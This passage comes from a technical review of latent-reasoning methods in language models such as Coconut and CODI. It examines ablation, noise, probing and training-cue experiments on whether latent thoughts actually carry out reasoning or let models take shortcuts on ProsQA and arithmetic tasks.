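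A label at 93 per cent before any latent reasoning is strong evidence that the model settles on its answer early, since chance would give 50. But if the model had copied the label from thought to thought, the figure should have stayed near 93. The researchers interpret the dip as probability moving around without productive computation. The recovery suggests that the model takes its final answer from its hidden states over the question, or that the thoughts hold the label in a form the output layer doesn't pick up well.

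### The same answers with no latent thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared answers rather than accuracy alone, since accuracy can stay the same when predictions change. They studied Coconut and CODI. CODI jointly trains a model to reason in writing and in latent thoughts, and aligns its hidden states in the two modes at a key token. Their base models were GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Besides the two logic datasets, they used GSM8k-Aug, a collection of school arithmetic problems.

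The table shows how much of the reasoning each model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing (the stable match defined earlier). For the written-chain models, the researchers removed whole steps.

| Base model | Dataset | Written chain | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 | PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2 | GSM8k-Aug | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
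| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |

For the GPT-2 Coconut model on ProsQA, the standard deviation is also zero, so on each of the 500 test puzzles the model gave the same answer with no latent thoughts as with six. On arithmetic, the latent thoughts clearly have an effect, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe could often decode the expected calculation from them when the answer was correct.

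Yet Coconut had seemed to gain a lot from latent reasoning on ProsQA. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, a GPT-2 model trained to answer immediately scored 76.0 per cent and the Coconut model scored 98.0. In a workshop version of their work, they said the puzzles might be too easy to test latent reasoning, or the gain might come from Coconut's training rather than from the extra computation when it answers. Coconut's training includes written solutions, which the direct-answer model never sees. The GPT-2 version of Coconut also trained for 50 epochs, compared with 25 for the direct-answer model.

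To separate the effects of training from those of computation, Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained single models that could answer immediately, after a written chain, or after latent thoughts. A control token selects the mode, so all three modes share the same weights and training. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, immediate answers and latent reasoning both scored 94.2 per cent on ProsQA, while the written chain scored 88.2. With Llama, immediate answers and latent reasoning both scored 99.8. The 22-point advantage had disappeared, which favours the second explanation.

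This experiment trained one model in all three modes, which directly rewards it for answering immediately and could teach it a shortcut that an ordinary Coconut model would not learn. The early-stopping test used ordinary Coconut models, so it does not have this problem, and it gave the same result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that a model might still do some form of search while it processes the question. Their evidence shows that the latent thoughts are unnecessary on these datasets, but not that the model answers without reasoning.

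### Noise and the strength of supervision

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* tests whether the training method determines how much a model relies on its latent thoughts. The study classes Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, because their training puts few direct constraints on the intermediate thoughts, and compares them with two strongly supervised methods, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. SIM-CoT, which the study applies on top of CODI, trains each latent thought so that a decoder can reconstruct the corresponding written step from it. CoLaR trains latent thoughts to match the average representation of several consecutive tokens in the written chain.

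On ProsQA, varying the number of latent steps again barely changed accuracy for Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, even with no steps, while CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. On arithmetic, accuracy generally rose with more steps, although CODI on Llama still solved about 30 per cent of the problems with no steps.

The researchers then corrupted the latent thoughts instead of removing them. Just before the model gave its answer, they added random noise to the latent token's embedding, with a standard deviation of 100 in every component. For GPT-2, the expected length of such a noise vector is about $100\sqrt{768} \approx 2{,}771$, while the average latent embedding has a length of 24.42. The noise was therefore more than a hundred times larger than the signal. These are the accuracies on ProsQA before and after:

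| Method | Supervision | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | weak | 97.8% → 89.0% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | weak | 80.8% → 80.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 80.6% → 75.6% | 100.0% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | strong | 77.5% → 46.8% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written chain | – | 81.0% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

Noise barely affected Coconut's answers. The GPT-2 model scored 89.0 per cent under noise, though an appendix gives 97.8; either figure supports the conclusion. The comparison with the written chain, which scored zero, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise stopped that model from producing a usable answer at all. A model that had lost its reasoning but could still choose between two candidates would score about 50 per cent.

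The study also examined attention in one ProsQA puzzle. As Coconut wrote each token of its answer, "gerpus", the ten tokens it attended to most were all in the question. This ranking leaves out the single highest token, which regularly attracts attention whatever the content. In one arithmetic example, most of the ten were latent thoughts. The two examples illustrate the proposed difference but cannot establish how common it is, and attention weights don't show what an answer depends on.

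The study concludes that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. CoLaR supports this, but SIM-CoT, also strongly supervised, hardly relied on its latent thoughts for ProsQA. So the kind of supervision probably matters as well as its strength.

Changing Coconut's own training had a clearer effect. The researchers combined the next-step scoring mentioned earlier with mixing examples from earlier stages into later ones. With both changes, accuracy on ProsQA fell from 93.6 per cent normally to 4.4 per cent under noise. With either change alone, it stayed above 93 per cent under noise. Again, a score far below 50 per cent means that the noise disrupted the output itself. Even so, the contrast shows that a Coconut model's insensitivity to its latent thoughts depends on the training schedule and isn't an inevitable result of passing hidden states back as inputs.

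### What the supervision study found about breadth-first search

Hao and colleagues suggested that latent thoughts work like a breadth-first search, which examines everything one hop away, then everything two hops away, and so on. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* tests this idea on arithmetic with GPT-2, where the Coconut model showed the least shortcut behaviour.

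The standard model first had to be fixed because, when given fewer latent thoughts than usual, it often answered immediately instead of writing the remaining steps. Mixing earlier-stage examples into later training solved this and raised its normal accuracy on GSM8K-Aug from 34.1 to 41.1 per cent.

The researchers then had the repaired model take between one and five latent steps before continuing in words, and they sampled 100 continuations after each number of steps. For comparison, they had a model write the same number of initial steps in words, always choosing the most likely token, and sampled the rest in the same way. If a latent thought keeps several possibilities open, its continuations should vary more than those that follow written steps.

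The samples for a problem varied more after one latent step than after one written step, with an average of 18.8 different next steps against 3.7, and 28.4 different final answers against 9.3. With more latent steps, the number of next steps rose slightly to 20.4 after two, then fell to 15.8 after five. The number of final answers fell throughout, also reaching 15.8. The study argues that a true breadth-first search would accumulate possibilities as it went deeper, and describes this pattern as implicit pruning.

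The additional candidates did not make the model more accurate either. After five latent steps, at least one of the 100 samples was correct for 69.1 per cent of the problems, compared with 44.1 per cent after five written steps. But the most common answer was correct for 39.4 per cent of the problems after latent steps, compared with 43.6 per cent after written steps.

The decline is only weak evidence against a search. An arithmetic problem has a single answer and doesn't branch like a ProsQA graph, so a model making progress should consider fewer final answers as it goes on. The variety among samples is also ambiguous, because one vague hidden state can produce many different samples without holding several distinct lines of reasoning. The experiment also doesn't cover ProsQA, where Hao and colleagues reported the search.

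The study also proposes a trade-off in which weaker supervision preserves more possibilities but encourages shortcuts. With GPT-2, the improved Coconut gave 15.8 different answers per problem, while the strongly supervised CoLaR gave 3.2. The Llama results fit this trade-off less well, since CoLaR gave 7.6 and the weakly supervised CODI gave 6.4.

### Larger models and planted cues

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, applied Coconut to models of seven to eight billion parameters but did not use ProsQA. In their swapping test, they trained Llama 3 8B on PrOntoQA, then gave it 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The model had to answer each question with latent thoughts or written steps from another question.

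Exchanging the written steps lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent and changed 52.8 per cent of the answers. Exchanging the latent thoughts changed 17.9 per cent of the answers, but about as many became right as became wrong, and accuracy went from 60.9 to 61.0 per cent. However, the model had not learned to use latent thoughts on MMLU, because its Coconut training was on PrOntoQA. MMLU also tests factual knowledge, so intermediate steps may have been of little use. The test shows that latent thoughts need not matter in a larger model, but it is weaker evidence about problems on which the model has learned to use them.

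In a steering test, Zhang and colleagues tried to make four models answer cheerfully. They trained linear probes to separate happy from neutral hidden states, then used them to shift the hidden states at the reasoning positions towards happy. In Llama 3 8B, shifting the states at the written steps raised the share of answers that GPT-4o judged successful from 26 to 100 per cent, while shifting the latent thoughts raised it only from 3 to 3.75 per cent. The other three models also responded more to changes in their written steps, as did most of the models in a similar test with harmful requests. But cheerful written steps naturally lead to a cheerful answer, so this test measures influence over tone more than influence over the solution of a problem.

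The same researchers also planted misleading cues in Coconut's training data. For MMLU, they made option C correct for about 75 per cent of the training questions. On a balanced test, about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with about 30 per cent after normal training. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several sources, they added a long passage about the correct answer without identifying it as correct. After this training, the model's accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the passage favoured the right answer, 13 per cent without a passage, and close to zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer.

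Coconut can clearly learn a planted cue, but Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that latent thoughts encourage this. They report that on HotpotQA the share of errors that followed the passage rose from 20 per cent after the first epoch, when the model still wrote out its reasoning, to nearly 100 per cent from the second, when latent thoughts were introduced. The second epoch also gave the model more practice with the cue, so the rise could have happened without latent thoughts. The right comparison would be a model trained to write out its reasoning for just as long on the same data, but they report results on these tests only for Coconut. They describe their explanation of why Coconut relies on shortcuts as largely speculative.

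### Whether scale would change the result

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues find Coconut's behaviour on ProsQA especially striking because Hao and colleagues designed the puzzles to require exploring several paths. If a model takes a shortcut even there, they doubt that a larger model or a more complex benchmark would by itself produce reasoning in superposition.

Their explanation is that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. To test this, they averaged the input vectors of several random tokens and fed the mixture to Pythia-1B, an open model with saved versions from throughout its training. The entropy of its predictions collapsed in the final layers, but stayed near its maximum in a copy with random weights. The collapse appeared gradually during pretraining, and GPT-2 still showed it after Coconut training. Small models trained from random weights,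 however, showed signs of superposition.

They also tested pretrained models of up to 70 billion parameters with Soft Thinking, a method that feeds back a weighted average of likely tokens and requires no training. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, replacing the average with its single most likely token hardly changed the hidden states, whose mean cosine similarity was 0.996 (1 would mean the same direction). Most of these averages were already close to a single token, but mixtures with equal weights collapsed as well. These results extend the case against superposition to much larger models, but they don't show that those models have an answer before they reason.

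The direct evidence on early answers comes from models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Without latent thoughts, the three SmolLM2 models solved three, two and zero fewer puzzles, so nothing suggests that larger models use latent thoughts more. But the largest one solved all 300 puzzles either way, so latent thoughts could not have improved its score. Larger models also usually have more layers and can fit more hops into one pass, so ProsQA becomes a poorer test of latent reasoning as models grow.

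The arithmetic results are more useful here, because no model solved all the problems. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* found that, under noise, Coconut kept 56 per cent of its normal accuracy on Llama (20.6 out of 37.0 per cent) and 11 per cent on the smaller GPT-2 (3.8 out of 34.1). Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise found that Llama needed less of its latent reasoning than GPT-2 to settle on an answer. The researchers also fine-tuned the two base models differently, so size may not be the only cause, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that larger models would rely more on latent thoughts.

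It gives less support to the doubt about harder benchmarks. Both base models used their latent thoughts far more on arithmetic than on ProsQA, so the task does affect whether a model needs them, even if it does not produce superposition. A more direct test would be to lengthen the ProsQA chains until a single forward pass could no longer solve them, and check whether the target still led at step 0.

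## The case that latent steps carry the reasoning

Unlike the fine-tuned GPT-2, small Coconut models trained on ProsQA from random weights fail most of the puzzles without their latent thoughts, and those thoughts favour the intermediate entities in roughly the right order. But the idea that latent thoughts carry out a search predates these experiments and came from work on the fine-tuned GPT-2.

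### The original claim

When Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut in December 2024, they reported that it solved 97.0 per cent of the ProsQA test puzzles. The same GPT-2 model solved 77.5 per cent when trained to write out its steps and 76.7 per cent when trained to answer immediately. They attributed Coconut's advantage to search. A model that writes out its steps has to commit to a word at each one. In one of their examples, the written-chain model reached a dead end and then made up a statement that let it continue.

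They also varied how many latent thoughts the trained Coconut model took before writing the remaining steps in words. With more thoughts, it was right more often, invented fewer statements, and less often followed a valid path to an entity the question had not asked about.

Hao and colleagues base their case for a search on what the model would write after each thought. In their main example, the start entity, Alex, has four neighbours. After one thought, the neighbour "lempus" was the most probable, at 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87. It descends from a different neighbour, "grimpus", so the model had not committed to lempus. The researchers compare this to a breadth-first search. Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after one thought and more concentrated after two. The model also judged entities more accurately when they were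 close to the end of a path, so the researchers suggest that latent reasoning helps by postponing the choice until little of the path remains.

A spread of probabilities is weak evidence of a search, because a model that writes out its reasoning is also uncertain just before it picks a word. The switch from lempus to a descendant of grimpus is better evidence, but the model attends to the whole question at every step, so it could have found the better branch at the later step instead of tracking it from the earlier one. The gain from additional latent thoughts is also ambiguous, because each one replaced a written step, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to write something false.

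Hao and colleagues' own two control models are more informative. Both went through the same training stages as Coconut but without latent thoughts. One had nothing in place of the deleted steps, and the other had pause tokens, which give a model extra positions to compute in but don't feed its hidden state back as an input.

| GPT-2 trained with | ProsQA | School arithmetic (GSM8k) |
|---|---|---|
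| Written chain | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Immediate answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's stages, pause tokens | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut's stages, nothing in place of the steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |

On ProsQA, the staged training alone produces nearly all of the gain, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck there. On arithmetic, the model without latent thoughts is 12.5 points worse than Coconut. The original experiments therefore provide stronger evidence for latent reasoning on arithmetic than on ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed to demonstrate it.

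*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* later reported a result consistent with this. A GPT-2 Coconut model solved 41.7 per cent of MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, after four latent thoughts, 70.0 per cent after five and 71.7 per cent after all six. Some of the shortfall at four may arise because the model was stopped earlier than in its last stage of training. The effect also depends on the model and the problems, since a CODI model, also built on GPT-2, improved only from 92.8 to 94.4 per cent.

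### How one vector can hold a search

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that latent thoughts can carry out a breadth-first search. They did this by specifying the weights of a two-layer transformer that does it. Let $V_c$ be the set of entities that can be reached from the start entity in at most $c$ hops, and let $u_v$ be the embedding of entity $v$. In their construction, the latent thought after $c$ steps is

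$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

The thought is a sum of the embeddings of every entity reached so far, scaled to length one. This is superposition in its purest form. For Mira's puzzle, it gives:

| Thought | Entities in it | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | Mira | 1.00 |
| $t_1$ | Mira, sorn, tavin | 0.58 |
| $t_2$ | Mira, sorn, tavin, plim, brole, lurr | 0.41 |
| $t_3$ | Mira, sorn, tavin, plim, brole, lurr, keth | 0.38 |

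No path leads from Mira to vost, so vost's weight stays at zero. Keth ends with the higher weight, 0.38, so the model answers keth.

To get from one thought to the next, the construction uses embeddings at right angles to each other, so that the dot product of $u_v$ with a thought is positive if the thought contains $v$ and zero if it doesn't. Each statement takes up three tokens in the input, for the source entity, the entity it leads to and a marker that ends the statement. The computation then runs as follows:

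1. The first layer copies both entities of each statement into the vector at its marker, in separate compartments.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every marker whose source entity it contains. For $t_1$, these include the markers of "tavin is a brole" and "sorn is a plim", but not that of "drusk is a neff".
3. Attention adds the entities at the other end of those statements to the thought, which extends every branch by one hop.
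4. The feed-forward part of the layer removes small stray values and gives the remaining entities equal weight.
5. After the last thought, an answer token compares the two candidates' weights and outputs the candidate with the larger one.

The model needs $D$ thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the largest number of hops separating any two connected entities. For written chains, the best known result for a transformer with a fixed number of layers requires a number of steps that grows with $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of entities. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a model writing out a chain has to pick one branch at a time and may have to backtrack.

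The theorem does not prove that written chains need that many steps. Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work. The theorem also does not show that training will find these weights, or that they would be useful in a deeper network. The construction needs the loop because one pass through its two layers advances the search by only one hop. A 12-layer network might complete several hops before its first latent thought.

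### What trained two-layer models do

To see whether training produces something similar, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from random weights on ProsQA puzzles of three or four hops, with a single token for each entity. Using latent steps, the model solved nearly all of them. Two-layer models that wrote out their steps or answered immediately solved about 75 per cent, and a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps solved 83 per cent. Guessing would solve 50 per cent.

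In the first layer, each marker attended almost entirely to the two entities of its statement, as in the construction. For the second layer, the researchers measured how much attention each latent thought paid to a statement, summed over the attention heads. These are the averages:

| Statements whose source entity is | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| out of reach at this step | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
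| within reach | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| newly within reach | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| newly within reach and on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model largely ignores statements that it cannot use yet, which is the central feature of the search. The construction treats all reachable entities alike, but the trained model favours the newest ones and especially those on the correct path. Similarity to the current thought follows the same order, highest for entities on the correct path and lowest for unreachable ones. By the fourth step, this looks more like following one path while keeping some alternatives open than like an even search.

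The training schedule explains part of this pattern. It requires the model to name the $i$-th entity on the correct path after $i$ thoughts, so we should expect a high score for the correct next entity, as in a written chain. The attention and similarity that the wrong branches retain are more interesting, because no training example rewards those branches.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a variant in which the label was a random entity at the right distance from the start. The best prediction for such a label is an even spread over all the candidates. This variant also solved nearly all the puzzles, and its thoughts still favoured the correct path, although the intermediate stages never identified that path. The model must have learned this preference from the final answers, or from some feature of the graphs that correlates with them.

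*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* mainly tracks this symbolic model through six latent thoughts. In one illustrative puzzle, entities near the start gain probability first and soon lose it, deeper entities gain it later, and answer candidates gain it last. Step-by-step reasoning would produce this order.

An experiment in the same study tests whether a thought contains anything useful besides its leading entity. During the early steps, the researchers converted the thought into its most probable token, added that token to the input and let the model continue. The target then took markedly longer to emerge. Altering the thought by a comparable amount without converting it left progress largely unaffected. The result supports superposition, because reducing several candidates to one should discard the alternatives. However, the conversion also inserted a written token at a point where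 the model's training may never have included one, and the comparison did not insert a token.

When the answer to a puzzle had formed by the third thought, later thoughts corrected some answers and made others wrong, with little net gain. The researchers call this stage "answer revision" and argue for stopping early. On ProsQA, a simpler explanation may be that the fifth and sixth thoughts go beyond the model's training. According to Zhu and colleagues, the model learned to answer after as many thoughts as the puzzle has hops, which is three or four.

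### Removing the thoughts from models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models of the same kind with 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers, all with hidden states of 768 numbers, and then removed their latent thoughts. The main results come from one model of each depth. An appendix gives means and standard deviations for three training runs with different random seeds.

| Layers | Main result: with thoughts | Without | Three runs: with thoughts | Without |
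|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 30.9 ± 8.4% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 96.9 ± 1.2% | 33.2 ± 25.0% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 83.4 ± 2.5% | 67.9 ± 5.5% |
| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 71.7 ± 8.8% | 54.4 ± 23.4% |

The two-layer model's drop of about 80 points is the most striking evidence that latent thoughts matter. But lost reasoning can't explain the whole drop, because a model that guessed between the two candidates would score about 50 per cent. If the model had to choose one of the two, a score of 13.8 per cent would mean it picked the wrong one 86 per cent of the time, which it could do only if it could tell them apart.

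The more likely explanation is that the model was free to name any entity and often named neither candidate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues don't specify how they scored these models. But the narrowest models, with hidden states of only eight numbers, score between 25 and 41 per cent even with latent thoughts, which would be odd if they were choosing between two candidates. Because the training schedule ties the entity to the number of thoughts, a model with no thoughts may name an entity near the start or give no sensible answer.

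Removing the thoughts therefore breaks the output, so the score no longer measures whether the model favours the right answer. The two-layer model might still have given the right candidate a higher probability than the other, but the researchers did not compare the two probabilities as they did for the fine-tuned models. The two kinds of model do differ, though, because the small models need latent thoughts to produce an answer, while the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 96.6 per cent without them even when it had to write its own answer.

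The results for deeper models conflict. According to the main text, adding layers does not lead a model to take a shortcut, even at the size of GPT-2. In the appendix, however, removing the thoughts lowers the score by about 65 points at two and four layers but only about 16 at eight and twelve, and the commentary there is that deeper models can extract the answer without latent thoughts. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same runs, because three scores with a mean of 83.4 and a standard deviation of 2.5 could not include one of 95.2.

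### What the small models' thoughts contain

The entity beliefs fit the appendix better. In the two- and four-layer models, belief moves towards the correct next entity at the intermediate steps. In the eight- and twelve-layer models, the target appears early and no intermediate entity ranks first, as in the fine-tuned GPT-2.

On four-hop puzzles, the two-layer model's latent thoughts mostly favour the correct next entity but give a considerable share of the probability to the wrong neighbours. This pattern is an average over puzzles, so it could appear even if each thought held only one entity. However, the researchers also calculated the entropy of the predictions for each hidden state before averaging. In the two-layer model, entropy is higher at latent thoughts than at the corresponding written steps, the reverse of what they found in the fine-tuned GPT-2. Single thoughts therefore spread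 their probability over several tokens, although entropy doesn't show whether those tokens are the neighbours.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on written chains before introducing latent thoughts. Its beliefs were slightly more concentrated on the correct next entity but otherwise similar, so learning to write the steps first did not remove the spread.

### Width and depth

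Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then found that width, the length of the hidden state, affects the accuracy of these small models much more than depth does. Two-layer models solved 67.1 per cent of the puzzles at a width of 128, 75.4 per cent at 256, 91.6 per cent at 384 and 96.7 per cent at 768. No model with a width of 64 or less solved more than 68.3 per cent, even with 12 layers. When they kept the total at about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model of width 768 solved 96.0 per cent, while a 12-layer model of width 320 solved only 72.4 per cent.

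Zhu and colleagues' construction suggests why width should matter. It needs a separate direction for every token in the vocabulary, in each of three compartments. With Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' 40-token vocabulary, this comes to a width of 120, plus some for position. A real model could pack the directions more tightly by making them only nearly at right angles. But the trained models needed about three times that width before they passed 90 per cent, so the construction does not predict how much width is enough.

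Depth appears to affect whether the model needs its latent thoughts. At a width of 384, removing them lowered the two-layer model's score by 33.8 points and the four-layer model's by 57.8, but the eight-layer models' by only 8.4 on average. The 12-layer models of width 320 lost 2.4 points. Very narrow models lost hardly anything at any depth, and most of them scored between 53 and 68 per cent with or without the thoughts. These results suggest that a model comes to depend on latent thoughts when its hidden states are wide enough to hold several entities at once and it has too few layers to finish the puzzle in one pass. Most of the evidence for superposition comes from models that meet both conditions.

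### Chains of arithmetic in CODI

ProsQA offers two candidates, so a model can be right without following the path. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used problems in which every intermediate value matters and the answer is one of 50 numbers. They trained small three-layer models with CODI, the method that aligns a model's latent reasoning with its own written reasoning, and gave them six latent thoughts. A problem is a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, which the model combines by the rule

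$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5 after subtracting 50. The answer $s_3$ is then 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem.

The logit lens revealed $s_2$ throughout the latent phase, at an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, compared with 0.02 by chance. Linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. The last input could not be recovered from the latent thoughts. It went directly from the question to the answer position, where the model combined it with $s_2$. The thoughts therefore contained the intermediate result but could not have contained the answer, which depends on the last input.

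Liang and Pan then tested whether the model uses this value. They took pairs of problems with the same last input but different values of $s_2$, and transferred the hidden state from one problem to the other. Transferring it at the marker before the first thought changed the answer to the one for the source problem in 90.1 per cent of cases. This fell to 80.1 per cent at the first thought, 71.5 at the second, and nearly zero by the fifth. In a separate experiment, they prevented the answer position from attending to the latent thoughts and the markers around them, and accuracy fell from 100 to 3.8 per cent. Restoring access to only the second thought raised accuracy to 97 per cent, while restoring access to only the opening marker raised it to 4.9.

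These results show that the latent thoughts carry an intermediate value that the answer needs. But on two-hop problems, the results don't show that the thoughts compute that value. $s_2$ could already be read at the opening marker, so the model had completed the first hop while it processed the question.

Three-hop problems provide better evidence of reasoning within the loop. In these problems, $s_2$ appeared early in the latent phase and $s_3$ near its end, the same order a person would calculate them in. Most of the models Liang and Pan trained showed this sequence, though in some only $s_3$ was readable.

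On problems with four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate values could be read from the thoughts. On a five-hop problem, for example, $s_4$ appeared early and $s_5$ late, but $s_2$ and $s_3$ did not appear. Varying the number of thoughts between 1 and 20 on 31-hop problems did not produce a longer sequence of intermediate values.

Liang and Pan explain this partial path by how much information each step preserves. If an input is 10, multiplying by it modulo 50 gives only five possible results, so ten different earlier values lead to each. Later steps don't depend on which of the ten it was. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information in this way. The answer to a long problem therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs and a rough summary of what came before.

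When 50 is replaced with a prime number, no step loses information. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value disappeared from the thoughts. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a second task, where they directly controlled how much information each step destroyed. The partial path is therefore a reasonable shortcut where the problem allows it, but the loop did not learn to carry out a long calculation step by step, even when no shorter method would work.

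CODI also trains the model to write out its steps, and this mattered more than aligning hidden states. Removing only the alignment left the late intermediate values in place, while removing both eliminated them. The latent steps seem to come from training on written ones, and Coconut's staged training also starts with written steps.

### Why fine-tuned models differ

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models trained from scratch, fine-tuned models, and ready-made models such as QwQ-32B using Soft Thinking, which involves no training. Replacing Soft Thinking's averaged tokens with single ones hardly changed QwQ-32B's hidden states. The entropy of its predictions also changed from layer to layer almost exactly as in ordinary written reasoning, and when the predictions were uncertain, the alternatives tended to be prepositions or punctuation marks rather than different lines of reasoning.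 Soft Thinking did not improve accuracy either. Its best result on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 96.8 per cent, compared with 97.1 per cent or slightly more for written reasoning. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of superposition.

They attribute the difference mainly to pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to one next token. The collapse of mixed inputs during Pythia's pretraining supports this, but their comparison with random weights is weaker evidence than it looks. An untrained network makes no definite prediction about anything, so its high entropy doesn't show that it represents several candidates at once. The two-layer model that first learned written chains also kept its superposition, so training on next-token prediction doesn't always destroy it, although training on a few thousand puzzles isn't comparable to ordinary pretraining.

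A habit of committing to one token would also explain only part of the fine-tuned GPT-2's behavior. A model with this habit could still commit to tavin, then brole, then keth, and its latent thoughts would carry the reasoning without superposition. Something else must explain why GPT-2 skips the intermediate entities.

Depth is a plausible reason. GPT-2 has 12 layers, and in the three-run results the 12-layer models trained from scratch lost much less without their thoughts than the two-layer ones did. This remains uncertain because the runs varied so much. The difference is also smaller in the main results, where the loss was 57.1 points at 12 layers and 80.7 at two. Width can't be the reason, because GPT-2 and the small models that depend on their thoughts both have hidden states of 768 numbers.

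Hao and colleagues offer another explanation that involves pretraining. On GSM8k, Coconut improved on immediate answers by 5.7 points with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.4 points with an eight-billion-parameter one. Both gains were far smaller than with GPT-2. They suggest that larger models have had so much training on language that switching to latent reasoning is harder for them. They did not test this, and the larger Llama model also had less room to improve, since it already solved 42.2 per cent of the problems when answering immediately.

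The training schedule may matter as much as any of these. The small models had to name a particular entity after each number of thoughts. The fine-tuned models had to write the remaining steps and the final answer in the early stages, then only the answer once latent thoughts had replaced all the steps. In the supervision study described earlier, a pretrained model with a revised schedule lost nearly all its accuracy on ProsQA when noise corrupted its thoughts. Pretraining therefore does not prevent a model from depending on its latent thoughts.

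Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' two kinds of Coconut differ in pretraining, training schedule and vocabulary, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these three changes. It would help to train a pretrained GPT-2 on the small models' schedule and a 12-layer model with random initial weights on Coconut's original schedule. If the GPT-2 tracked the path and the 12-layer model favoured the target from the start, the schedule would be the main cause of the difference.

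## Whether an early answer is a surface guess or a computation across layers

The model could reach an early "keth" in Mira's puzzle by counting the statements that lead to each candidate, or by working out the hops in successive layers. Entity beliefs can't distinguish the two because they come from the top layer, after either computation has finished.

The early lead that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found in fine-tuned Coconut could reflect either a guess or sound inference. To tell which, researchers can change the puzzles so that counting and inference give different answers, or look for the intermediate entities inside the forward pass.

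### Five models, one set of puzzles

Cheng and Zhang changed the puzzles. They trained five variants of a small transformer from random weights on 400,000 puzzles from ProsQA-Ext, their extended version of ProsQA. Each network has four layers, four attention heads per layer and hidden states of 256 numbers. The variants differ in what happens between the question and the answer:

| Variant | Before the answer, the model | The answer can draw on |
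|---|---|---|
| Direct | does nothing further | the question |
| Chain of thought | writes out the shortest chain of statements | the question and the chain |
| Pause-token | processes six identical filler tokens | the question and the filler positions |
| Full-latent | produces six latent thoughts | the question and the thoughts |
| Bottleneck-latent | produces six latent thoughts | the thoughts only |

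The two latent variants learned only from questions and answers, without written solutions or Coconut's training stages. That approach had not worked well for Hao and colleagues, but they had far fewer training puzzles.

All the training puzzles had three to six hops. On new puzzles of the same lengths, both latent variants were almost always right and the pause-token model came close. The chain-of-thought model did well overall but got worse as the puzzles grew longer. The direct model was less accurate than the others and varied more between training runs.

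Cheng and Zhang then tested the same models on puzzles of seven to twelve hops. The latent variants did best, with the bottleneck model slightly ahead. The direct and pause-token models did clearly worse, and the chain-of-thought model came last, although it was the only one trained on worked solutions.

### Reversing the count

In puzzles built like ProsQA's, fewer statements tend to lead to the correct candidate than to the wrong one. To test whether the models use this cue, Cheng and Zhang made matched pairs of puzzles. They redirected one or two statements that were not on the correct path to either the correct candidate or the wrong one.

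Suppose Mira's puzzle also had statements about gadds and hulms, which have no connection to Mira. In one version, every gadd and every hulm is a vost, so one statement leads to keth and four lead to vost. In the other, they are keths, so three statements lead to keth and two lead to vost. Mira is a keth in both versions, but a model that relies on the count gets the second version wrong.

The direct and pause-token models were much less accurate when the correct candidate had the higher count, on both short and long puzzles. The latent models' accuracy changed far less, and the chain-of-thought model's hardly changed. But when another set of pairs reversed the cue among the start entity's neighbours, the chain-of-thought model often took a wrong first step and gave a wrong final answer, while the other four models' results barely changed.

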